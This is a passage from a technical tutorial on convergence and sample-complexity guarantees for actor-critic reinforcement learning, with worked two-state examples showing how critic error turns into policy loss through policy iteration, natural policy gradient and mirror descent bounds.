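# Finite-sample guarantees for actor-critic reinforcement learning, and how critic error affects the final policy

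## What is an actor-critic method, and what does it mean for one to converge?

Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards which actions to take. They train an actor and a critic at the same time. The actor is the policy, a rule with adjustable parameters that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The critic is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow under that policy, and the algorithm uses this estimate to update the actor, choosing which actions to make more likely.

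Konda and Tsitsiklis's *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* describes actor-critic methods as a combination of two other approaches. Actor-only methods use simulation to estimate directly how to change the policy's parameters, but those estimates can be very noisy. Critic-only methods learn to predict reward and derive a policy from the predictions, with few guarantees that the policy will be good. Combining them creates a new difficulty, because the critic has to estimate the value of a policy that keeps changing, and the policy changes based on the critic's imperfect estimates. Theorists want to know whether the actor and critic together reach a good policy, and how much data that takes.

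### States, rewards and values

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and the learner does not know them. The policy π_θ(a|s) is the probability that an actor with parameters θ takes action a in state s.

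The goal of training is to maximize the expected reward J(θ), which is usually defined in one of two ways. The discounted version is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps in the future is multiplied by about 0.37. The average-reward version is the long-run mean reward per step, without discounting, which suits tasks that never end.

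The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under the current policy. Q(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after that. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better a is than what the policy does in s on average. In the average-reward version, a plain sum of rewards would grow without limit, so V and Q instead sum r − J, the excess of each reward over the average.

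### The policy gradient theorem

The actor climbs the gradient ∇J(θ), the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest. Computing it looks hopeless at first. A change in θ alters which states the policy visits as well as what it does in them, and the visits depend on the unknown P. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for both ways of adding up reward, removes the difficulty:

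∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s,a) ∇log π_θ(a|s) ]

The expectation is over the states the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them, and over the actions it takes there. In the discounted version, a visit at time t has weight γᵗ, and scaling these weights to sum to one puts a factor of 1/(1−γ) in front of the expectation. The formula contains no derivative of the state distribution.

In the discounted case, the proof starts by writing V(s) as the sum over actions of π(a|s)Q(s,a). The product rule then gives two terms for each action, ∇π(a|s)Q(s,a) and π(a|s)∇Q(s,a). The immediate reward and the transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so ∇Q(s,a) is γ times the expected ∇V(s′), which can be expanded in the same way. Repeating the expansion leaves a sum over states of ∇π times Q, where Q already includes the effect of each action on later states. Each state's contribution is weighted by how likely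 the policy is to reach it and discounted by how many steps that takes.

The agent can get every term in the formula from experience except Q, which it has to estimate. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm uses the total reward that followed the action. That estimate is right on average, but it is noisy because it depends on chance at every later step. A critic replaces it with a learned prediction, which is less noisy but adds bias whenever the prediction is wrong.

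Subtracting any function of the state alone from Q leaves ∇J unchanged, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. Subtracting V gives the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). A critic that has learned only V can estimate the advantage from a single transition with the temporal-difference (TD) error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), whose expected value given s and a is the advantage.

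### One step, with numbers

Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, both analyse the textbook online algorithm in the average-reward setting. Its critic is linear: V̂(s) = φ(s)·ω, where φ(s) is a fixed list of features of the state and ω a list of weights to learn. This is function approximation, and it spares the critic a separate table entry for every state. A further number η estimates the average reward. One step runs as follows:

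1. In state s, draw an action a from the policy; observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Compute the TD error δ = r − η + φ(s′)·ω − φ(s)·ω.
3. Update the average-reward estimate: η ← η + β(r − η).
4. Update the critic: ω ← ω + βδφ(s).
5. Update the actor: θ ← θ + αδ∇log π_θ(a|s).

α and β are the step sizes of the actor and critic. The analysed version also pulls ω back whenever its length exceeds a fixed limit. The critic's target includes the critic's own prediction for s′, which is called bootstrapping. The discounted-reward version omits η and multiplies φ(s′)·ω by γ.

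An example environment has two states, Low and High. The action "up" leads to High and "down" leads to Low, whatever the current state. A step that begins in High gives a reward of 1, and a step that begins in Low gives 0. The actor has one parameter θ per state and chooses "up" with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)). Both parameters start at 0, so it initially chooses each action with probability 0.5. The critic has a single feature, which is −1 in Low and +1 in High. Under the initial policy, the average reward is 0.5, V is −0.5 in Low and 0.5 in High, and the advantage of "up" is 0.5 in either state. The perfect critic therefore has η = 0.5 and ω = 0.5.

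Suppose training has only reached η = 0.4 and ω = 0.3, and both step sizes are 0.1. The state is Low, the sampled action is "up", the reward is 0 and the next state is High. Then δ = 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.2. The average-reward estimate η falls to 0.36 and ω falls to 0.28. The gradient of log π is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the actor's parameter for Low rises to 0.01, and the probability of going up from Low rises from 0.5 to 0.5025.

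The actor moved in the right direction, but with the perfect critic δ would have been 0.5 and the step two and a half times as long. The critic got worse, with both of its numbers moving away from 0.5, because a single transition is a noisy sample. Over the four equally likely transitions, the expected change in ω is +0.02, which is towards the right answer.

### Three schedules

Actor-critic methods differ in how fast the actor moves relative to the critic. In a double-loop method, the actor stays fixed while the critic makes many updates, and then the actor takes one step. For example, Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning*, run about k critic updates before the k-th actor update. This is comparatively easy to analyse because the actor is doing ordinary gradient ascent with a small error in the gradient, but it requires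 a lot of data. In the versions that Wu and colleagues criticise, the critic starts from scratch each time even though the policy has barely changed.

A two-timescale method updates the actor and critic at every step but shrinks the actor's step size α faster than the critic's step size β, so that α/β tends to zero. Wu and colleagues let α fall like t^(−3/5) and β like t^(−2/5), so α/β falls like t^(−1/5) and is ten times smaller after 100,000 steps than at the start. The policy then changes so slowly relative to the critic that a proof can treat the critic and actor one after the other.

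A single-timescale method keeps α/β fixed, as in the worked example. Most practical implementations do this, and it is the hardest case to analyse because a proof can never assume that the critic is accurate for the current policy. Chen and Zhao bound the errors of the actor, the critic and the average-reward estimate jointly, and show that all three shrink together if the ratio is below a problem-dependent threshold.

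### Independent samples and single trajectories

Many proofs assume that each transition is an independent draw from the policy's stationary distribution, the long-run frequencies with which it visits states. Real data come from one trajectory, where each state depends on the last. The mixing time measures how much this matters. It is the number of steps until the state distribution barely depends on the starting state. Under the coin-flip policy, the two-state environment mixes in one step. Under a policy that stays put with probability 0.99 in each state, the distribution takes about 310 steps to come within 0.001 of the long-run frequencies, and most of the transitions in that time are nearly identical.

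An algorithm can generate independent samples by running a trajectory until it has mixed and keeping only the end. Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, count each such draw as one sample. To convert their sample count to real transitions, they multiply it by the sum of 1/(1−γ) and a bound on the mixing time. With γ = 0.99 and a mixing time of 300, that is a factor of 400. Chen and Zhao prove a bound that, after T steps, shrinks like 1/√T under independent sampling and like (log T)²/√T on a single trajectory. At a million steps, the (log T)² factor, which theorists usually ignore, is about 190.

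### Three kinds of critic error

Let ω*(θ) be the weights at which TD learning would settle if the policy stayed at θ forever. The critic's error in state s at step t then splits exactly:

V̂(s) − V(s) = [φ(s)·ω*(θ_t) − V(s)] + φ(s)·[ω_t − ω*(θ_t)]

The bracket containing V(s) is approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data because no choice of weights reproduces the true values. If the feature in the two-state example were 1 in both states, the critic would always assign Low and High the same value, and its typical error under the coin-flip policy would never fall below 0.5. Chen and Zhao write ε_app for the largest root-mean-square size of this error over all policies the actor can represent. A term in ε_app remains in their final bound however large T becomes, and it is one source of what later sections call the error floor.

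The gap between ω_t and ω*(θ_t) has two causes. Statistical error comes from having finitely many noisy samples, as in the step where ω moved from 0.3 to 0.28. Tracking error comes from ω*(θ_t) changing as the actor updates θ_t. If the actor raises to 0.6 the probability of going up from High, the weight that gives the correct difference in value between the two states shifts from 0.5 to about 0.556, so a critic with ω = 0.5 is now wrong even though ω has not changed.

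Wu and colleagues separate these in a formula. With actor steps shrinking like t^(−σ) and critic steps like t^(−ν), their bound on the average squared gap is, up to constants,

1/t^(1−ν) + (log t)/t^ν + 1/t^(2(σ−ν))

The first term is what remains of the critic's initial error, the second is sampling noise, and the third comes from the drift of the policy. Raising ν makes the noise shrink faster, but it also brings ν closer to σ, which makes the drift term shrink more slowly. Raising σ as well would fix the drift term but slow the actor, whose own error term shrinks like 1/t^(1−σ). The paper's choice of σ = 3/5 and ν = 2/5 balances these effects, so that all three errors shrink at about t^(−2/5).

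### What a convergence theorem can promise

An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that, for one version of their two-timescale algorithm, the gradient norm drops below any positive threshold infinitely often with probability one, but their result doesn't bound how many steps this takes. A finite-sample guarantee bounds the error after T steps. This bound gives the sample complexity, which is the number of environment transitions that suffices to reach accuracy ε. Sample complexity is written in a form such as O(ε⁻²), where the O omits constants that depend on the problem and can be large.

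Most of these theorems concern stationary points, which are policies where the gradient is zero. J is not a concave function of θ, so a stationary point need not be the best policy, and a small gradient does not guarantee a good one. In the two-state environment, a policy that goes up with probability 0.001 in both states earns 0.001 per step, while the best policy earns 1. The norm (length) of its gradient is about 0.001, so the squared norm is about a millionth, and this nearly worst policy scores very well on a squared-gradient criterion.

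Global convergence means reaching the best achievable expected reward, up to a stated error, and requires extra conditions. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) relies on a lemma for table-based softmax policies, which states that the gradient norm is at least a constant times the shortfall in reward. The constant shrinks with the smallest probability that the policy gives to a best action, which is 0.001 in the example above.

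Theorems also differ in which policy they cover. Chen and Zhao bound the expected squared gradient averaged over the steps of training, while Wu and colleagues bound the smallest one during training. Neither bound covers the final policy, which is the one people usually keep, but a last-iterate guarantee does. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, compare published results for methods that update actor and critic together. Their own result is the only one in the comparison that is global, covers the last iterate, and uses a single trajectory and a single timescale. It is for a tabular critic.

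### Two meanings of ε

Papers differ on whether ε bounds the gradient norm or its square, which changes the exponent in the sample bounds they report. Suppose a method reaches ‖∇J‖² ≤ ε after Cε⁻² samples, for some constant C. If the goal is instead ‖∇J‖ ≤ ε, the squared norm must be at most ε², and the same theorem gives C(ε²)⁻² = Cε⁻⁴ samples. Under either convention, reaching a gradient norm of 0.01 takes C × 10⁸ samples, and halving the norm takes sixteen times as many. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues use both conventions for the same earlier papers, giving ε⁻² in their introduction and ε⁻⁴ in their comparison of results.

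The distinction matters when comparing stationary-point results with global ones. If the gradient norm controls the shortfall in reward, then a shortfall of ε needs a gradient norm of order ε, and so a squared norm of order ε². A theorem that brings the squared norm down to ε in order ε⁻² samples therefore needs order ε⁻⁴ samples to bring the reward shortfall down to ε. The 2026 result of Kumar, Dahan and colleagues reaches that shortfall in order ε⁻² samples, which is far stronger than a stationary-point theorem with the same exponent.

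Papers also differ in what they count when they state a rate. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro count actor updates, and with a fast enough critic they need order ε⁻² of them to bring the squared gradient norm down to ε. But they draw about k new critic samples before the k-th actor update, so K updates use roughly K²/2 transitions, or about fifty million for ten thousand updates. Wu and colleagues add up these samples and get order ε⁻⁴ transitions for the same squared norm.

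## How does an error in the critic turn into a worse policy?

The actor's update replaces the true value Q in the policy gradient theorem with the critic's estimate Q̂. The critic's error under the current policy is e(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a). This error includes approximation, statistical and tracking error, which all distort the actor's update in the same way.

### The bias in the gradient

In the discounted setting the gradient is 1/(1−γ) times E[Q(s,a)∇log π(a|s)]. Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2021), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, write a general version in which the visited states come from one set of dynamics and the critic from another. In ordinary actor-critic training the states are real and only the critic is wrong. Subtracting the true gradient from the one that the actor follows then leaves

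bias = 1/(1−γ) · E[ e(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) ]

If the critic's error e is the same for every action in a state, it drops out of the expected policy gradient, just as V does when it is subtracted from Q. For example, a critic whose Q estimates are all 50 too high still gives the right gradient on average, but individual samples are noisier because the extra 50 multiplies ∇log π for whichever action the policy sampled. The table-based natural policy gradient avoids this noise too. It multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its scaled estimate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which removes the common factor exactly.

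The bias therefore depends on how the error differs between actions in the same state. If e stays within ε of an offset that depends only on the state, and the norm of ∇log π is at most G, then the norm of the bias is at most Gε/(1−γ). An error that differs between actions still adds no bias if it is uncorrelated with ∇log π, which is the idea behind the compatible features of Sutton and colleagues.

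Critics that learn only V are less forgiving. Let e_V(s) = V̂(s) − V(s). The expected TD error, given the state and action, is

A(s,a) − e_V(s) + γE[ e_V(s′) | s,a ]

The middle term depends only on the current state, so it averages out. The last term does not, because the action influences the next state. An error in V̂ is guaranteed to be harmless here only if it is the same in every state.

The two-state environment from the worked example shows both effects. The critic had η = 0.4 and ω = 0.3, but both should have been 0.5. In Low, the expected TD error is 0.2 for "up" and −0.4 for "down", while the true advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. The actor's expected gradient depends on the difference between the two actions, which is 0.6 instead of 1, so the gradient has the right direction but only 60% of the correct size. The errors in η and in V̂(Low) as the value of the current state don't affect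 this gradient. If ω were negative, the gradient would point in the wrong direction.

Longer returns reduce the effect of the critic's error on the training target, but they add noise. If the target adds up m real rewards before using V̂, the error in V̂ is multiplied by γ^m, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.99 at m = 1, 0.37 at m = 100 and 0.007 at m = 500. *Warm-Start Actor-Critic* (Wang, Lin and Zhang, 2023) analyses a linear critic trained on m-step returns and splits the error it causes in the actor's gradient into a part from having finitely many samples and a part from cutting the return off after m steps. The analysis assumes that the features can represent every target, so any approximation error would add to these two parts. In the paper's bound, taking more actor steps with a fixed critic shrinks one term but does not change the term from critic error.

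### A small error with a large price

An agent moves between two rooms, Left and Right, choosing at each step which room to go to next. Choosing Left gives a reward of 0.5 and choosing Right gives 0.69, whichever room the agent is in. With γ = 0.99, always choosing Right has value 0.69/(1−0.99) = 69, and always choosing Left has value 50. Because the rewards don't depend on the current room, V is the same in both rooms under any policy that behaves the same way in both.

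Now suppose V̂ is 0.1 too high in Left and 0.1 too low in Right. The estimate for choosing Left is 0.5 + 0.99(V + 0.1), and for choosing Right it is 0.69 + 0.99(V − 0.1). The estimate for Left is higher by 0.198 − 0.19 = 0.008, so an actor that follows this critic goes Left at every step and collects 50 instead of 69. A critic error of at most 0.2% of the value therefore reduces the policy's return by 28%. More training does not help if the critic makes the same error each time.

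### The bound for approximate policy iteration

The oldest bounds concern policy iteration, in which the actor switches completely, in every state, to the action with the highest r + γV̂(s′). Suppose that V̂ is within ε of V in every state, for every policy that comes up. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, gives the classical result that the loss in value, in the worst state and after many iterations, is at most

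2γε/(1−γ)²

The two factors of 1/(1−γ) have different causes. In a single decision, an error of ε in each of two next-state values can make an action look best when it is worse than another by up to 2γε. The new policy can repeat that mistake at every later step, so its value can be lower than the old policy's by up to 2γε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 19.8, and the loss in the two-room example comes close to it.

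The second factor comes from repeating the whole procedure. An exact greedy step shrinks the gap to the best policy by at least a factor of γ. Critic error adds up to 0.198 in the first decision and up to 0.99 × 19.8 afterwards, 19.8 in all. So

gap after the update ≤ 0.99 × gap before the update + 19.8

and this recursion settles at 19.8/0.01 = 1980. It also shows that old errors fade, since an error made 100 iterations ago enters with weight 0.37. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, prove an error-propagation result of this kind and conclude that someone with a limited budget of samples should spend more of it on the later iterations.

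*Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant, 2023) includes a second source of error in the bound. If the actor's new policy falls short of the greedy one by up to ε′ per decision, the bound grows by ε′/(1−γ)². An actor that takes a few gradient steps instead of switching fully to the greedy policy makes this error even with a perfect critic.

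### The performance difference lemma

Natural policy gradient has a much better bound, and the tool for proving it is an exact formula for the difference between two policies. Let d′ be the discounted distribution of states that a policy π′ visits, scaled to sum to one. Then for any other policy π,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A^π(s,a) ],  with s drawn from d′ and a from π′

The proof sums γᵗ[r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)] along a trajectory generated by π′. All the V^π terms cancel except the first, leaving the discounted reward of π′ minus V^π(s₀). Given the state and action, the expected value of each bracket is the action's advantage under π, so taking expectations gives the formula. The formula therefore uses the old policy's advantages at the states the new policy visits.

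Now let π′ be the best policy π\* and let π be the actor's policy π_t after t updates:

J\* − J(π_t) = 1/(1−γ) · E_{s∼d\*} Σ_a [π\*(a|s) − π_t(a|s)] Q_t(s,a)

Because the distribution d\* is the same for every t, we can add up the shortfalls of all the policies state by state, without tracking how the state visits change during training.

Writing Q_t as Q̂_t − e_t separates out the critic's error, e_t. In each state, the action probabilities under π\* and π_t differ by at most 2 in total, so if |e_t| ≤ ε, the error contributes at most 2ε.

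The other part measures how much better π\* looks than π_t according to the critic. Here the form of the update matters. Let K_t be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_t to π\* in a given state, a measure of how far the actor's probabilities are from the best ones. With step size α and critic values that span a range B, one update changes it by

K_t − K_{t+1} ≥ α Σ_a [π\*(a|s) − π_t(a|s)] Q̂_t(s,a) − α²B²/8

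So whenever the critic rates π\* well above π_t, the actor moves measurably closer to π\*. It can't do so forever, because K starts at no more than log|𝒜| for a uniform initial policy over |𝒜| actions and never falls below zero. Summing over T updates and dividing by αT gives

average shortfall ≤ 1/(1−γ) · [ log|𝒜|/(αT) + αB²/8 + 2ε ]

With α of order 1/√T, the first two terms vanish as T grows, leaving 2ε/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

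The first two terms are not negligible for realistic T. With two actions, values between 0 and 100 and the best choice of α, they come to about 5900/√T, so reducing them to 1 takes about 35 million updates. The guarantee also covers the average over all the policies from training, not the last one.

### What 1980 and 20 mean

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every policy has a value between 0 and 100. A bound of 1980 on the loss is therefore vacuous, because even the worst policy satisfies it. The bound doesn't imply that the policy is bad, so good results in practice don't contradict it. The policy iteration bound falls below 100 only if ε is less than about 0.005, which is one part in 20,000 of the value range.

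The bound still describes how the worst case grows with the horizon 1/(1−γ). According to Murthy and colleagues, it is tight for unichain problems, where each policy has a single set of recurring states. So no argument that uses only the largest critic error can improve on it for policy iteration in general. They add that approximate policy iteration does much better in practice. Real critic errors rarely follow the most damaging pattern.

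The bound of 20 means that if the best policy is worth 69, the average policy from natural policy gradient is worth at least 49 in the long run. The actor in the two rooms ends at 50, close to that limit. With a direct Q critic, the loss can get even closer to the bound. If the critic overrates one action by ε and underrates another by ε, and the second is actually better by slightly less than 2ε, the critic ranks the worse action higher and the loss is just under 2ε/(1−γ). Any better guarantee therefore has to use more information about the problem or the error than the error's maximum size.

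### The action gap

One such piece of information is how far apart the actions' values are. Farahmand and colleagues define the action gap in a state with two actions as |Q(s,1) − Q(s,2)|. If Q̂ is within ε of Q, the critic can rank the actions wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε. In the two rooms the gap is 0.19, and the errors could close a gap of up to 0.198. If the reward for Right had been 0.70, the same critic would have ranked the actions correctly and a greedy actor would have lost nothing.

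The policy's loss is not proportional to the critic's error, because it also depends on the gap in true value between the best action and the alternative. When the gap is large, choosing the wrong action loses a lot of value, but only a large critic error can cause that choice. When the gap is tiny, mistakes are likely but lose little. For a given critic error, the loss is greatest when the gap is just small enough for the error to make the worse action look better.

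Farahmand and colleagues assume that the share of states with a nonzero gap of at most x is at most c·x^ζ, for some constants c and ζ. If the critic's error is at most ε, a greedy actor can choose a worse action only in states where the gap is at most 2ε, and it loses at most 2ε there. Its average loss per decision is therefore at most 2ε·c(2ε)^ζ. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then c = ζ = 1, and an error of 0.1 gives an average loss of at most 0.04, compared with 0.2 without the assumption. Reducing the error to 0.01 lowers the bound a hundredfold, to 0.0004.

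Their algorithm also uses the gap to train the policy, which is a classifier that predicts the action with the highest critic value. Each state is weighted by its estimated gap, so that the classifier's limited capacity goes to the states where the choice of action matters most.

Over a long horizon, the gap between the values of different actions is small relative to the values themselves. If the agent can undo an action one step later, the action changes the total reward by about one step's reward, while the total may be near 100. In the two rooms, the critic has to detect a difference of 0.19 between numbers as large as 69. So a critic can predict values very well by the usual measures and still be useless for choosing actions.

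### Errors in rarely visited states

The bounds so far use the largest error over all states and actions, which training does not control. A critic learns by reducing its average squared error on the states in its data, and this average can be low even when the error is large in a state that rarely appears in the data.

In the two-state environment, the nearly worst policy goes up with probability 0.001 in both states and spends 0.1% of its time in High. If V̂ is exactly right in Low and 2 too low in High, the root-mean-square error over visited states is 2 × √0.001, or about 0.063, which looks small. But the true value of High is 1 higher than that of Low, and the critic estimates it as 1 lower. The actor therefore learns to go up even less often, so it visits High less and collects less of the data that would correct the critic. An error of 0.063 in each state would not have caused this,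 because the estimated difference would still have been at least 0.87.

The best policy spends all its time in the state High, 1000 times as much as the current policy does. This ratio, called the distribution mismatch, limits how many times larger the mean squared error can be over the best policy's states than over the training states. Here the error reaches that limit, at 4 compared with 0.004.

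Rémi Munos started a line of work that builds such ratios into the policy iteration bound, and Farahmand, Scherrer and others refined it. Let ν be the distribution of states in the data and μ the distribution of starting states that one cares about. Let c(i) be the smallest number such that no sequence of i policies, starting from μ, can reach any state with more than c(i) times its probability under ν. The concentrability coefficient is a discounted average of these numbers,

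C = (1−γ)² Σ_i (i+1) γⁱ c(i)

and the bound becomes 2γ√C/(1−γ)² times the root-mean-square error under ν. It replaces an error that nobody can measure with one that training reduces, at the price of √C.

The coefficient C can be infinite. Scherrer describes a problem in which the agent can move from the first state directly to any of infinitely many others. No distribution ν can give substantial probability to all of them, so c(1) is infinite for every ν. With N destinations instead, at least one has probability 1/N or less under ν. C covers every sequence of policies, including ones that no sensible algorithm would produce, so it has to account for a policy that always goes to that destination.

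A much milder condition suffices for some algorithms. Conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford, 2002) mixes a small share of the new greedy policy into the old one at each update. Scherrer's bound for it needs only that ν covers the states that the best policy visits, so a ν equal to the best policy's distribution gives a coefficient of 1. However, the conservative method can need far more iterations. For a greedy-step error of 0.1 and values up to 100 with γ = 0.99, Scherrer's iteration counts are about 700 for the direct method and 71 million for the conservative one. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) also analyses a third algorithm that gets nearly the conservative guarantee at nearly the direct speed. It does this by storing every policy it has produced and playing them in reverse order, so its memory use grows with the number of iterations.

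### Actor progress and critic error in one recursion

The policy iteration bound fails for average reward, because multiplying it by 1−γ to get a loss per step leaves 2γε/(1−γ), which goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. Murthy and colleagues prove a replacement for problems in which every policy keeps visiting every state. With exact greedy steps, the loss is at most 2ε/p, where p is the smallest long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state. If p is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 4, which is too large to be useful when the reward can't exceed 1. It still goes to zero as the critic error goes to zero.

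Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, give a finer account that separates what the actor does from what the critic gets wrong. Their algorithm, policy mirror descent, picks new action probabilities in each state that score well under Q̂ but stay close to the current ones. Measuring closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives natural policy gradient. They minimize cost; for reward, their version of the performance difference lemma is

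J(π′) − J(π) = E_{s∼d′} Σ_a [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q^π(s,a)

where d′ is now the long-run distribution of states under π′ and the factor 1/(1−γ) has gone.

Let Δ_t be the shortfall J\* − J(π_t), and let χ be an upper bound on how many times more often the best policy visits any state than the current one does. Two numbers describe the critic's error:

- A_t is the size of the error in the critic's estimate of the actor's latest change, from π_t to π_{t+1}, averaged over the states that the new policy visits.
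- B_t is the size of the error in its comparison between π_t and the best policy, averaged over the states that the best policy visits.

The proof begins with an inequality for the mirror descent update. Up to the factor α_t, the critic's score for π\* exceeds its score for π_{t+1} by no more than the decrease in the actor's distance from π\*. Split that difference in scores at π_t. The critic's estimate of how much π\* improves on π_t is at least Δ_t − B_t. Its estimate of how much π_{t+1} improves on π_t is never negative in any state, so moving from the new policy's states to the best policy's states multiplies it by at most χ. That makes it at most χ(Δ_t − Δ_{t+1} + A_t). Putting the pieces together gives

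Ψ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/χ) Ψ_t + (χA_t + B_t)/χ

Here Ψ_t is Δ_t plus D_t/(χα_{t−1}), where D_t is the distance from π_t to the best policy, and the step size α_t has to grow by a factor of at least χ/(χ−1) at each update. If A_t and B_t never exceed A and B, the first term of the recursion shrinks geometrically and the shortfall settles at or below the error floor

χA + B

If the critic's error is at most ε everywhere, A and B are at most 2ε, so the floor is 2(χ+1)ε. When χ = 10, the initial shortfall term falls a hundredfold in 44 updates. For the same χ, ε = 0.1 gives a floor of 2.2, which is again vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1. Lowering the floor to 0.1 requires ε below about 0.0045.

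B_t is the same quantity that produced 2ε in the averaged bound for natural policy gradient. The recursion has an additional term, χA_t, but in exchange it gives a guarantee for the last policy, reached at a geometric rate. It holds for any critic, including a neural network, but using it still requires bounds on A_t and B_t.

### The floor for linear critics

For a linear critic, Arda and Eryilmaz replace the largest error with two root-mean-square errors over the current policy's states and actions. One is the approximation error ε_app and the other the statistical error ε_stat. The floor becomes

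2(χ√C₊ + √C\*)(ε_stat + ε_app)

C₊ is the average squared ratio of how often the next policy visits each state-action pair to how often the current policy does. C\* is the same quantity with the best policy in place of the next one. More data reduces only ε_stat, and the amount needed depends on how fast the environment mixes.

The two-state environment shows how much the multiplier can vary. Suppose the policy goes up with the same probability in both states, and that probability starts at 0.5 and only rises. Then χ is at most 2 and C₊ and C\* are at most 4, so the floor is at most 12 times the critic error. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 gives a floor of 0.12, which is informative. If the probability starts at 0.001 instead, χ is 1000 and C₊ and C\* can each reach a million, because the pair "up in High" occurs once in a million steps. The multiplier is then about two million, even though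 the critic can be as accurate on its own data as in the first case.

### Why larger actor steps do not raise the floor

In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, a larger step lets more noise into the parameters, but in this recursion the critic errors A_t and B_t are not multiplied by α. The critic's error acts only by changing action probabilities, and the absolute changes in any state sum to at most 2, however large the step. As α grows, the update approaches the greedy choice, and a greedy actor with a wrong critic chooses wrongly but with limited loss. The step size does appear in Ψ_t, where a large α shrinks the term for the remaining distance.

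Arda and Eryilmaz tested this on a three-state problem, adding random errors of up to 0.01 to exact values. They ran three schedules, with step sizes that started at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and grew by 5% per update, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The schedules converged at very different speeds, but all settled at a shortfall of about 0.00003. The theoretical floor for that experiment is about 6, so the test supports the claim that the floor doesn't depend on step size but provides little evidence about its level. The experiment also drew new errors at every update, and a persistent error, like the one in the two rooms, does more damage to the policy.

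The result depends on the critic's accuracy staying fixed, and a larger actor step can affect this in two ways. In a single-timescale method, it changes the policy faster and so raises the tracking error. It can also raise C₊, which is 1.08 if the two-state policy goes from 0.5 to 0.6 but 4 if it goes from 0.5 to 1. The theorem for linear critics assumes a limit on C₊ in advance. Small steps also help because many of them average out the noise of separate critic estimates, so each estimate only needs to have low bias. With a few large steps, every estimate must be accurate, so Arda and Eryilmaz do the averaging inside the critic.

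### Losses that a biased critic forces

Upper bounds don't show whether a biased critic must make the policy worse. Wang and colleagues study this question for warm starts, where online training begins from a good policy learned from offline data. They treat each actor-critic update as an exact policy iteration step plus a perturbation, and let b_t be the average loss in value from the perturbation. Without bias, their bound on the gap to the best policy shrinks faster than geometrically when the policy is close enough to optimal. With bias, they derive a lower bound on the gap that combines the starting policy's influence, which fades like γᵗ, with a discounted sum of the biases from all past updates. They conclude that if every b_t is positive, the gap never closes, however good the starting policy is.

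The lower bound can't hold in general as stated. When b_t = 0, it implies that each update leaves at least γ times the previous gap, but in the two-room example exact policy iteration switches from always Left to always Right in one update, which reduces the gap from 19 to 0. A weaker bound does hold, and its proof is simpler. An exact step can't produce a policy better than the optimal one, so an update that falls short of the exact step by b_t leaves a gap of at least b_t. Past biases need not accumulate, because a later accurate step can remove their effect.

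Their b_t also covers the whole update, including the actor's own errors, and they give no lower bound on it in terms of critic error alone. In the two-room example, critic error can be the only cause of a worse policy. Suppose natural policy gradient starts from a nearly perfect policy that chooses Right with probability 0.999, and the critic keeps its error of 0.1 in each room. With a step size of 1, each update multiplies the odds of Left by e^0.008. After about 860 updates, the actor chooses Left half the time, and its return, which started near 69, continues to fall towards 50.

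## How many samples does a critic need to judge a fixed policy?

The error floors in the previous section take as given the critic's approximation and statistical errors, whose sizes depend on the features, the discount factor and the data. Holding the policy fixed removes tracking error and leaves a prediction problem, in which a linear critic V̂(s) = φ(s)·ω learns the policy's values from transitions generated by that policy.

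### Where TD learning settles

In the discounted setting, the average direction of the TD update over the policy's stationary distribution is

g(ω) = E[ φ(s) (r + γφ(s′)·ω − φ(s)·ω) ]

If the features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, g is zero at exactly one set of weights, ω\*. At ω\*, the product of the TD error and each feature averages to zero, although the TD error itself may be nonzero in some states.

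V̂\* can also be described using two operations, T and Π. T turns a value function V into the expected r + γV(s′) in each state. Π turns any function into its closest linear fit, measured by root-mean-square difference over the states the policy visits. Then V̂\* = ΠTV̂\*, so looking one step ahead from V̂\* and refitting gives V̂\* back.

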